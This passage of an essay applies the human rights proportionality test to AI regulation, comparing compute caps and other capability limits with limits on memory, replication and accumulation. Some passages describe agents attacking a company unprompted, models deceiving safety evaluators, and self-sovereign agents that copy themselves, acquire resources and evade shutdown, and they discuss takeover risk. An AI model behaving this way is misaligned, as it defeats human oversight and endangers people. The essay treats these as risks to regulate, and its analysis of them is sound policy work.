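# Overseeing advanced AI while protecting human rights: limits on memory, replication and accumulation compared with limits on capability

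## What is being overseen, and how human rights law tests a restriction

Governments can restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. A law might cap the computing power a company may use to train an AI model, so that nobody builds a model above a certain level of ability. Another law might leave ability alone and require a permit before an AI agent may start copies of itself. Both laws are meant to keep AI systems under human control, and both restrict the engineers who build the systems, the companies that run them and everyone who would have used them. International human rights law has an established test for such restrictions, which applies equally to a fertiliser licence, a press law or a rule about software agents.

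A *model* is a program produced by training, in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, until the program performs its task well. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run the model. *Compute* is the computing power that training and running use. Each running copy is an *instance*, and one set of weights can support thousands of instances at once. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human input, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account.

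The compute cap is a *capability limit*. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, regardless of what its owner permits, and a capability limit caps that ability or an input to it. The cap applies before the model exists, while the permit applies afterwards and restricts something other than capability. A copy is exactly as capable as the original, so a thousand copies of a modest model break no capability limit, although together they can do far more work than one and are harder to find and switch off. The cap would forbid a very capable model even if its maker meant to run a single instance on one guarded machine, with no record of what it did the day before.

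Permits for copying are one of several kinds of rules that govern how AI systems persist, multiply and gain resources. *Replication* means creating more running instances of a system, whether people or the system itself creates them. *Persistent memory* is information that a system keeps after a session ends and uses later. *Accumulation* is the build-up of money, compute, data, access or legal rights under the control of an AI system or those who run it. A government needs *oversight* to enforce any of these rules. Oversight is supervision by people or institutions that can inspect, correct and stop AI systems and their makers.

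### What states and companies owe

Two treaties matter most, both from the United Nations. The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or civil covenant, covers life, privacy, expression and fair trial, among other rights. The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, or social covenant, covers work, health, food and the benefits of science. Of the two leading AI countries, the United States has ratified only the civil covenant and China only the social one. A committee of independent experts monitors each treaty and publishes "general comments", which explain how it interprets particular articles. General comments do not bind states as the treaties do, but most lawyers start with them.

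A state must respect, protect and fulfil human rights. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) gives examples for the right to science. To respect the right, a state refrains from arbitrary limits on internet access and unjustified obstacles to scientists collaborating across borders. To protect it, the state prevents private laboratories from experimenting on people without their free consent. To fulfil it, the state funds research and education and helps people access the results. When a right in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is violated, article 2 entitles the victim to an effective remedy, even if the violator acted as an official, and obliges the authorities to enforce that remedy.

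The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed that June, treat a state's duty to protect as a standard of conduct. A state is not automatically responsible for a company's abuse, but it becomes responsible if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress that abuse. It has some freedom in choosing those steps. A fatal accident at an AI company would therefore not prove that the state had broken the law. A clean safety record would not prove that the state had complied, either. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, on the right to life, a state may be in violation if it fails to address a foreseeable danger, even when nobody dies.

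Companies have a *responsibility* to respect human rights, which is weaker than a legal duty. John Ruggie, the special representative who drafted the principles, explained in his report to the United Nations that businesses should act with due diligence to avoid infringing on the rights of others, and should address harm they are involved in. *Human rights due diligence* is a continuing process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for its effects on people's rights. The principles apply to businesses of every size but create no new obligations in international law. Many of the largest AI developers have committed to them, according to *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, a 2024 essay from the digital rights organisation Access Now. However, a public commitment gives an injured person little basis for a lawsuit.

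For that reason, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wants states to write due diligence into law, above all for big technology companies. *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, a Just Security piece by human rights advocates, adds that the process should run from a system's design through monitoring after release to its possible withdrawal. This matters particularly for memory and copying, because a company that checks a model only at launch will learn nothing about what its instances later store or how many are running.

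### The people on each side of a rule

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives the right to life to "every human being", which does not include a running AI model. An official who switches off an instance does not take a life, but a person who relied on that instance for accounts or medical reminders may well lose something. A rights analysis therefore has to identify which people a rule protects and which it burdens, and the same rights tend to be at stake for both groups.

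| Right | Source | How a rule on AI could protect it | How a rule on AI could burden it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Civil covenant, article 6 | Prevents deaths from an attack on hospitals or power networks | Delays a medical tool that would have saved patients |
| Privacy | Civil covenant, article 17 | Limits what a system remembers about its users | Makes companies log and identify users so that inspectors can trace copies |
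| Expression | Civil covenant, article 19 | Curbs monitoring that makes people afraid to speak | Closes a tool with which people find and publish information |
| Benefits of science and freedom of research | Social covenant, article 15 | Keeps unsafe products away from the public | Stops an experiment, or prices small laboratories out of it |

Some restrictions burden people whom lawmakers did not intend to affect. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, gives the example of export controls on AI chips in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*. These controls can cut people off from computing power and scientific capacity in countries unrelated to the security concern. Efforts to trace where chips end up may make users' devices trackable. The brief also raises the risk of discrimination, because a rule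 against one country's companies can cast suspicion on that country's researchers and workers.

The connection between AI systems and freedom of expression is less obvious. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) extends protection to the means people use to spread information, including electronic means, and treats generic bans on particular internet sites and systems as incompatible with the covenant. An AI assistant that people use to look things up and draft what they publish fits fairly easily into that reasoning. Training a model is a harder case, and the comment, which predates today's chatbots, does not settle it.

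### When the duty to protect life calls for a restriction

The right to life supplies the best legal argument for any restriction on AI. States must adopt appropriate laws or other measures against all reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and the UN Human Rights Committee expressly includes threats from private persons and companies. Several of its examples are relevant to the debate about AI. States should prepare for radioactive accidents and for massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services. They should continuously supervise private hospitals and transport companies, and they must stop weapons of mass destruction from reaching non-state groups. The committee went further on autonomous weapons, saying that states should not develop them and put them into operation unless it is clear that their use conforms with the right to life. The duty also covers companies on a state's territory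 whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on lives abroad.

The duty covers only reasonably foreseeable threats, and it requires only reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on the state. The comment does not favour either a compute cap or a copying permit over the other.

Most of the disagreement is about the word "foreseeable". Access Now dismissed the graver fears as science fiction that will never come true and that distracts regulators from current violations, such as surveillance with AI tools and online abuse of women. Contributors to Just Security similarly objected that talk of existential risk leaves out the people whom AI harms most. They are right that present harm is enough to oblige states to act, but this does not rule out the larger dangers. Foreseeability depends on evidence, which changes, and the committee's own list includes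 disasters that most countries have never had. A state with good grounds to expect that AI agents could bring down a power grid could not excuse its inaction because none had done so yet.

So the duty to protect life can require a state to restrict AI. How far the state may limit expression, privacy and science in doing so is a separate question, which the test for restrictions is used to answer.

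### The four steps, tried on a fertiliser

The covenants word their limits differently. Article 19(3) of the civil covenant sets the conditions for restricting expression, and article 4 of the social covenant sets them for science. The privacy article forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference. The Global Network Initiative notes that UN bodies apply much the same conditions to privacy and expect safeguards such as independent oversight and access to a remedy. Even the ban on arbitrary deprivation of life includes necessity and proportionality. Together, these texts yield a *proportionality test* with four steps: a restriction must be set out in clear law, pursue a legitimate aim, be necessary, and impose a burden in proportion to its benefit.

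Ammonium nitrate is a good test case. Farmers use it as fertiliser, but it can also explode, by accident in a badly run warehouse or on purpose in a bomb. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights counts fertilisers among the material benefits of science, so restricting them affects a human right. Suppose a state requires a licence to store more than a tonne of ammonium nitrate.

The licence must be based on a clear law. In its general comment on freedom of expression, the UN Human Rights Committee requires a law that the public can read, that is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct, and that does not leave officials free to decide as they please. An act meets this test if it names the substance, the concentration and the one-tonne threshold, and lists the grounds on which the licensing office may refuse, but not if it lets a minister license "dangerous materials"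 as he sees fit.

A restriction must have a legitimate aim. Restrictions on expression must serve an aim from a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Restrictions on science must aim at the general welfare in a democratic society. Preventing fatal explosions meets either requirement, but the state must keep to that aim. If the licensing office starts rejecting farmers because they support the opposition, the restriction fails, even if the act is well written. The Global Network Initiative has a similar worry about AI, that a government may use the "race" against its rivals to justify whatever it wants to do.

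Necessity is usually the difficult part of the test. The measure has to be capable of achieving its aim, and where several measures could reasonably do so, the state must choose the one that restricts rights least. For example, the UN Human Rights Committee treats a ban on commercial advertising in one language, adopted to protect speakers of another, as unnecessary if the state could protect the language without restricting anyone's expression. Similarly, a total ban on ammonium nitrate would prevent explosions, but it fails the necessity test if licensing large stocks would reduce the risk about as much. The licensing requirement also fails if storage rules and a register of sales would be enough.

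The last step weighs a measure's burden on people's rights against its benefit, because a measure can pass the earlier steps and still be too burdensome. A fertiliser licence makes farmers pay a fee and wait for an answer, and perhaps makes a soil laboratory lose a season, but it is meant to prevent explosions that are rare and kill many people. The state can lighten the burden with an exemption for small stocks, a low fee, a deadline for decisions or a right of appeal. Many countries also license broadcasters, and the UN Human Rights Committee asks that the criteria for those licences be reasonable, objective, clear, transparent and non-discriminatory. It expects officials to respect proportionality both when they draft the law and when they decide each case. The same standards would suit an office that licenses fertiliser or one that issues permits for copies of an AI agent.

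A restriction can also become unjustified over time. The international drug conventions class certain substances as harmful and without medical or scientific value, which impairs research on them. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights found that some of the classifications rested on too little science, and pointed to credible evidence that cannabis helps treat certain epilepsies. It asked states to revise their policies regularly. It also applies a strong presumption against reducing people's access to science, and if a reduction is unavoidable, the state may keep it in place only as long as it is needed. This is a good reason to give any threshold for AI an expiry date, because the technology changes so fast.

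### Rights that allow no restriction

The four steps do not apply to some rights, because no aim can justify restricting them. The UN Human Rights Committee reads the covenant as permitting no exception to the freedom to hold an opinion. The bans on torture, slavery and medical or scientific experiments without free consent also have no limitation clause. These rights constrain rules about AI only narrowly, but an authority may not refuse a permit because of the applicant's politics, and no safety aim could justify searching the memory of AI systems to find and punish people for what they think.

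Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to suspend some rights when an officially proclaimed emergency threatens the life of the nation. The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it must immediately tell the other parties to the covenant which provisions it has suspended and why. Some rights can never be suspended, including the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, recognition as a person before the law, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Expression and privacy are not among them, so a government could in principle suspend parts of those rights during a real AI emergency. The right to life cannot be suspended, but it is not absolute. The UN Human Rights Committee explains that a person who kills in strictly necessary self-defence does not take life arbitrarily.

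### How much proof a restriction needs

The amount of evidence a state must bring depends on which right its rule restricts, and the two committees differ on this. To restrict expression, a state must demonstrate the precise nature of the threat in specific and individualised terms, and establish what the UN Human Rights Committee calls a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. Few forecasts about future AI systems could meet that standard.

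The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights allows more room for caution because it accepts the precautionary principle, under which a state acts against a possible unacceptable harm without waiting for full scientific certainty. Unacceptable harm includes harm that threatens human life and harm that is serious and effectively irreversible, and people who fear advanced AI describe its dangers in these terms. But the committee applies the principle much more readily to the use of scientific results than to research itself. Research keeps the full protection of article 4, and a state that limits the content of research must meet a strict burden of justification.

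On that reading, a rule about running copies of a finished agent is initially easier to justify than a rule about which models anyone may train, because copying is mostly use and training is often research. But a laboratory that studies how groups of agents behave has to run many copies, and a company that trains a bigger model to sell may be applying known methods more than discovering anything. A rule about copying must also be necessary, and a permit requirement does not protect people if anyone with the weights can ignore it.

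A cap on compute raises a further difficulty because, as the Global Network Initiative observes, interventions in AI infrastructure tend to affect expression and privacy indirectly and diffusely, which makes it hard to link the measure to a particular restriction. It concludes that the proportionality of such measures needs especially careful review, since their downstream effects can be so broad. A compute cap doesn't silence any particular person, but it prevents every use, including harmless ones, of the models that go unbuilt because of it, and the state has to count all of those lost uses as part of the burden.

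## Limits on capability, and when they suppress intelligence

People who oppose compute caps sometimes call them "intelligence suppression". The phrase is not a legal term, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. Critics use it for anything from a licensing rule to a request that companies slow down. It is more useful if it covers only capability limits that restrict general ability itself rather than a harm specified in law.

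Whether a cap on capability suppresses intelligence depends on what the law lets a developer do, not on the lawmaker's motive, since everyone who proposes a cap has some harm in mind. Suppose a company could prove that its new model would not help anyone build a weapon and would not escape its operators' control. The law targets a harm if it would then let the company train the model, but suppresses intelligence if it would still forbid the training because the model is too clever. A state might still have a good reason to hold back intelligence as such, and the proportionality test is the way to examine that reason.

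### Five measures that people confuse

A *ceiling* forbids any model above a certain level of ability, or any training run above a certain size, for as long as the law is in force. People who speak of "suppression" usually mean a ceiling, although critics often apply the word to weaker measures.

A *threshold for duties*, like a ceiling, is defined by a number. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per weight for every token, or piece of a word, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold. The developer would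 then have extra duties to regulators but could still train and sell the model. The threshold would act as a ceiling only if no developer could afford to meet those duties.

A *pause* stops training for a fixed time or until a set condition is met. A pause with neither an end date nor such a condition is a ceiling. The best-known request for a pause is an open letter from March 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

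*Coordinated slowing* lets capability keep rising, but at a rate that companies or governments agree on. Several companies have to take part, because one that slows down alone loses ground to the others. A *ban on one use* forbids a particular use of AI models, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, without limiting how capable the models can be.

### The case for a ceiling

The physicist Aguirre (2025) makes the fullest argument for a ceiling in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to put hard caps on the computation companies use to train AI models and to run them. He argues that people can manage systems with one or two of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence), such as a chess program that beats every human but can do nothing else. A system with all three at or above the highest human level could replace people wholesale, and Aguirre doubts that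 anyone could control something people can neither understand nor predict.

Even if researchers solved *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what people want, he thinks a few giant companies would absorb much of the economy, more people would gain the means of mass destruction, and rival states would consider war before letting an adversary pull ahead. So he would not build systems with all three properties. He would instead build what he calls Tool AI, which is powerful but lacks at least one of them. Much of the dispute over the burden of a ceiling is about whether Tool AI can deliver most of the medicine and science that people hope for. If it can, the public would lose much less from a ceiling than its critics fear.

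Aguirre fears a combination of properties, but his cap on training compute counts only operations, so it would restrict both an autonomous agent and a huge model that only designs proteins. It would stop some of the tools he wants people to have. His cap on running models restricts more than capability, because it also limits how fast a system works and how many copies its owner can run at once.

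The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, called for a broader limit in its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. Only the scientific condition ties the ban to a harm, since voters could keep the ban on a system that every scientist thought safe. Defenders of the public-support condition can answer that the public should decide whether to take a step this hard to reverse, but under human rights law a government would still need a better reason for the ban than unpopularity.

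In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a ceiling on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far ahead of human understanding. The ceiling could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

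The strongest argument for limiting intelligence itself is that the gap between people and machines may be the danger. If so, a system's record of good behaviour does not remove the danger, because people who cannot follow what the system is doing cannot tell when to correct it. It is still unclear whether supervision fails as the gap widens, since supervisors may be able to use other AI systems. OpenAI's own first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models. A developer could pass that test with better monitoring, so at least the first limit would target a harm rather than intelligence itself.

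OpenAI would measure the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of p₁, then p₂ for the one after, and so on for N tokens, its perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A better model would have a lower perplexity, perhaps 5, so a limit on intelligence would set a minimum perplexity.

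Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists the gaps in OpenAI's plan. The plan does not specify an initial limit, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored the limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step.

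### Slowing down instead of stopping

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI progress without setting an upper limit on capability. His September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and he thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

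In hindsight, Amodei rejects the pause proposed in 2023 because he thinks researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and he likens studying them for those dangers to studying human psychology in bacteria. He now considers models a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong, and believes an extra year or two before they reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, the value of a delay depends on the research done during it, so a state that imposed one would have to specify that research and end the delay if nobody did it.

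Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, despite his support, thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would do little about Amodei's first worry, because models that help to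 build their successors do so inside the laboratory.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race is likely to lead to bad outcomes but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His concern holds even if Amodei is sincere, because an agreement to slow down also protects the lead of whichever company is ahead when the agreement begins.

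Amodei then asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published a few hours before OpenAI's proposal. He still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he set out principles for a law, one of which directly concerns capability. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, and an agency would block the training or deployment of a model that passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds. Such a rule does not in itself suppress intelligence, because a developer with good enough safeguards may proceed, but it does limit capability for as long as nobody knows how to build those safeguards.

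Anthropic also postponed *pretraining* for its next model from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. The company has not stopped smaller research, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if he was unhappy with progress by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training begins. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, and that it released new models in November. The delay is probably real, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, but the disclosure does not let rivals check how long the delay lasts. OpenAI complains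 of the same problem. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, criticises Amodei for asking too little and for asserting without argument that careful companies can build advanced AI safely. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. The answer would separate two positions that the word "pacing" can cover. If developers can make powerful systems safe given time, slowing down is enough and a ceiling on capability is excessive, but if they cannot, slowing down only postpones the danger.

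### Why compute is an imperfect measure

Lawmakers like to regulate compute because they can measure it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is better suited to regulation than data or algorithms. Inspectors can detect large training runs because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms can be freely copied as files. Compute is also easy to measure, and a few companies dominate the steps in making advanced chips. These reasons don't show that systems trained with more compute are more dangerous, and the link between training compute and capability has been weakening.

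In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term *non-model gains* for improvements that do not come from a better base model. The group, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three sources of these gains.

*Inference gain* comes from spending more compute when a model answers a question. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and combine them. With one such technique, a small open model called Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A cap on training compute does not count the compute used to answer questions. Aguirre's cap on running models would cover some of it, but a small model that reasons for a long time on ordinary hardware would probably stay below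 any cap that lets normal businesses operate.

*Systems gain* comes from the software that people build around a model, such as tools, instructions and ways for several copies to divide up work. Google's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a *zero-day*, a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. Such a system costs little compared with pretraining, and once somebody knows how to build one, the method can spread to anyone.

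*Asset gain* comes from giving a model something its developer never had, such as classified data, details of dangerous pathogens or military hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining would have. Secrecy makes real asset gains very hard to estimate, but only the few organisations that hold such assets can make these gains.

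Better methods also weaken the measure. Watson (2025) notes in *Beyond Compute* that tweaks to learning algorithms can make modest models far more effective. Suppose a law bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and the compute needed for any given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could legally reach the forbidden level with an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. To maintain the same limit on ability, the legislature would have to lower the cap to that figure and then keep lowering it. Each cut would bring smaller companies, and eventually universities, under the ban.

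All this weakens the case for a compute cap but does not defeat it. Goemans and colleagues want other controls to complement rules about models, not replace them, and they observe that better base models make the complex systems built around them more effective. Limiting the base model would therefore also limit some of the gain from those systems. A cap could slow progress for a few years, but it is a poor way to hold capability at a chosen level.

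### A compute cap under the proportionality test

A cap helps meet the requirement that a law be clear. "No training run above 10²⁷ operations" gives an official far less discretion than "no dangerously capable models". The drafters would still have to define what counts toward the cap. If a company uses one model to write training data for another, for example, they must specify whether to add the two runs together. Otherwise, developers will split their training into runs that each stay under the cap.

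Preventing mass death or the loss of control over critical systems is a legitimate aim. A government that capped its rivals' computing but exempted its own favoured companies would be suspected of having another aim, which is roughly what the *Global Times* alleged about pacing.

Necessity is harder to show, because non-model gains let developers get around the cap and several milder measures exist. A state could require safety tests for models above the cap and block only those that fail, as Amodei proposes. It could also ban particular uses or limit how many copies may run. A defender of the cap has one good answer to the testing proposal, which is that a dangerous model might pass by deceiving its examiners. Testing is not a real alternative if regulators cannot tell safe models from dangerous ones, so the case for a hard cap weakens as tests improve.

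### Privacy, and control over the chips

Enforcing a cap also puts people's rights at risk. Sastry and colleagues examine several enforcement mechanisms, including an international register of AI chips, a duty on cloud companies to report large training runs, monitoring of what customers compute, and ways to control chips remotely. They warn that such measures could unintentionally threaten personal privacy, leak sensitive strategic and commercial information, and concentrate power.

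Enforcing limits on training could threaten privacy, because a cloud company that must spot forbidden training has to know who its customers are and something about what they run. Those customers may include a hospital that trains on patient records or a newspaper that searches leaked documents. An inspector who only counts computing operations learns little about either, but one who is allowed to examine the code and data could identify the newspaper's sources.

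Power can concentrate in the state as well as in companies. An authority that can switch off chips remotely could use that power against an opposition party or a foreign competitor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He also said that rules only large laboratories can afford would let them keep competitors out of the market. Diario TI reports that Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, which answers part of the complaint. Aguirre, by contrast, fears that without caps a handful of companies will hold the power and perhaps use it to take over governments. Both dangers are real, so a cap has to restrain the companies without giving any one office unchecked control of their hardware.

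Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails:

- leave small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing out of the controls
- research and use technology that protects privacy
- use compute controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs
- review periodically which technologies the controls cover
- give every control substantive and procedural safeguards

Several of these restate necessity and proportionality in technical terms. The exemption for small-scale computing protects ordinary people most, because a state that inspects only industrial data centres has no reason to look at anyone's laptop. But the exemption conflicts with a cap on computing that must keep falling as better methods let smaller machines reach the forbidden level of capability. The government must then either accept that its limit on capability has failed or monitor more and more people. A government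 that wants to respect privacy should commit in advance to letting the limit fail, and should pass a law that bars inspectors from examining computers below a fixed size.

### Free speech and the right to compute

American critics also invoke the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but let the government regulate what code does when it runs, as long as the rule is unrelated to the ideas in the code and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

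A compute cap looks more like the rule in *Corley*, because it applies equally to a model that writes sermons and one that writes tax returns. A model's weights also have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, since people don't read billions of numbers to learn what the author thinks. Users have a better claim than developers, because they lose a means of finding and publishing information. Their claim is still difficult when the model does not exist yet and they have other models to use. It would be much easier to make if a government capped compute only for companies whose chatbots criticised the government.

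Some US legislators want firmer protection for private computing. Montana's Right to Compute Act, adopted in 2025, treats restrictions on it as a matter of property and free expression. Under the act, state and local authorities may restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. The act also requires operators of critical infrastructure under AI control to write a risk management policy, so the legislature did not regard all AI regulation as an attack on liberty. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire, have proposed similar measures.

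Montana's wording is close to the human rights test, but stricter in one way. The word "demonstrably" leaves little room for the precautionary principle, which the UN committee on economic and social rights accepts. The committee could therefore accept a limit based on a forecast that superintelligence might escape control, while a Montana court could reject it. A valid federal cap would override the act. The act also only protects people from interference with computing resources they already have, so it benefits data centre owners most. The right to science in the UN covenant also covers access, which a rural school without computers needs and the act does not provide.

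### Whether a catastrophe would justify the burden

Defenders of a cap can concede all these drawbacks and still argue that they are small compared with human extinction. This argument deserves to be taken seriously. If a cap lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand, it would save 800,000 of today's eight billion people on average. Few safety laws save nearly that many, and most people would accept slower chatbots and some inspections in exchange.

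The same arithmetic can support the case against a cap. About 60 million people die each year. If a cap delayed by one year medical advances that would have prevented 2 per cent of those deaths, 1.2 million more people would die. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, cites his family's history to explain why he feels an urgency to build AI. Both calculations rest on invented figures, and nobody has reliable ones. The right to life therefore does not automatically favour a cap, even though the cap's defenders tend to invoke it.

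The irreversibility of extinction favours caution to some extent, because a society that has been too careful can still build the model later. This is a good reason to accept a heavy burden when the evidence of danger is solid, even if the probability is low. But irreversibility affects only how the burden is weighed against the benefit. The cap must still pass the necessity test, however terrible the catastrophe, because otherwise a government could justify almost any restriction by naming a large enough disaster.

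On present evidence, a threshold that blocks only unsafe models is easier to justify than a hard cap that blocks every model above a set level of capability. A hard cap is defensible as a backstop while regulators cannot test models reliably, provided that it expires unless the legislature renews it and that the government funds the research that would make it unnecessary.

### A hard case: AI systems that improve their successors

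Amodei's proposed law also contains a speed limit that doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories. It concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves its own code, design and training and then develops its successor without human involvement. Amodei says today's systems cannot fully do this but may be able to soon. A limited version already exists. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's systems.

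Under the proposal, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the competent agency could extend the wait (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Human researchers would study the new model during the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety and security work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. This is a fair criticism of the trial and a reason for a law to define the exemption.

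The rule has some features of a capability limit. Sastry and colleagues count human talent among the inputs that produce AI capabilities, and an AI system that does research supplies the same input. Withholding the newest model's labour therefore restricts an input to capability, as a compute cap does, but only temporarily. If each system helps to build the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six new systems a year, compared with 26 under a wait of 14 days. The law would limit how quickly capability rises but not the level it can reach, including for a company that relied on people and older models during the wait.

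The waiting period is a temporary capability limit that does not suppress intelligence. It is closest to coordinated slowing, and it bans one use of a finished model for a while. Two changes could turn it into suppression. If the agency could extend the wait indefinitely without giving reasons, it could stop progress at any level it chose, so a law would need to include grounds for extension and a right of appeal. If Congress permanently banned full self-improvement, the ban would rule out only one method of research as long as human researchers could do the work themselves. Once progress beyond some point required research that no human could follow, the ban would limit intelligence to that level, and its defenders would have to justify that limit.

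## The case for limiting memory, replication and accumulation instead

A capability limit does not govern what a finished system may keep, copy or own. A developer could comply fully with a compute cap and still release an agent that remembers every conversation, copies itself onto rented servers and pays for them with its own earnings. Governments could instead restrict memory, replication and accumulation without limiting how intelligent a system may be.

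No standard text argues for all three limits together, but several writers defend parts of the case, for different reasons. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, comes closest. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, thinks governments should restrict what AI systems can do and know before restricting how intelligent they are. However, the knowledge he would restrict is mainly secrets and dangerous know-how, not memory of earlier sessions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) covers memory, and argues that developers must govern whatever a long-running agent stores for as long as it exists. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, cover replication and money by describing agents that could fund and reproduce themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for agents, treats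 control over compute as a way to discipline them.

Together these works support an argument with four premises:

1. The harms that are hardest to reverse come from systems that carry their aims through time, exist in many copies and hold resources.
2. Governments can limit those properties without making a system worse at its task.
3. Memory, copies and money pass through places that people can inspect, such as data stores, hosting companies and payment systems.
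4. Limits on these properties burden people less than limits on capability do.

If all four are true, the necessity test favours these limits. A government could not justify a compute cap if these limits would give the same protection.

### Systems that nobody can switch off

Qu and colleagues call an AI system a *self-sovereign agent* if it can keep itself running by acquiring and spending resources such as money and compute, and can plan and act online without continuing human involvement. Such an agent can move or copy itself between hosts, so no single company or official can easily shut it down, and it changes its methods when conditions change. They describe the path to such an agent in four levels, each building on the one before.

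| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
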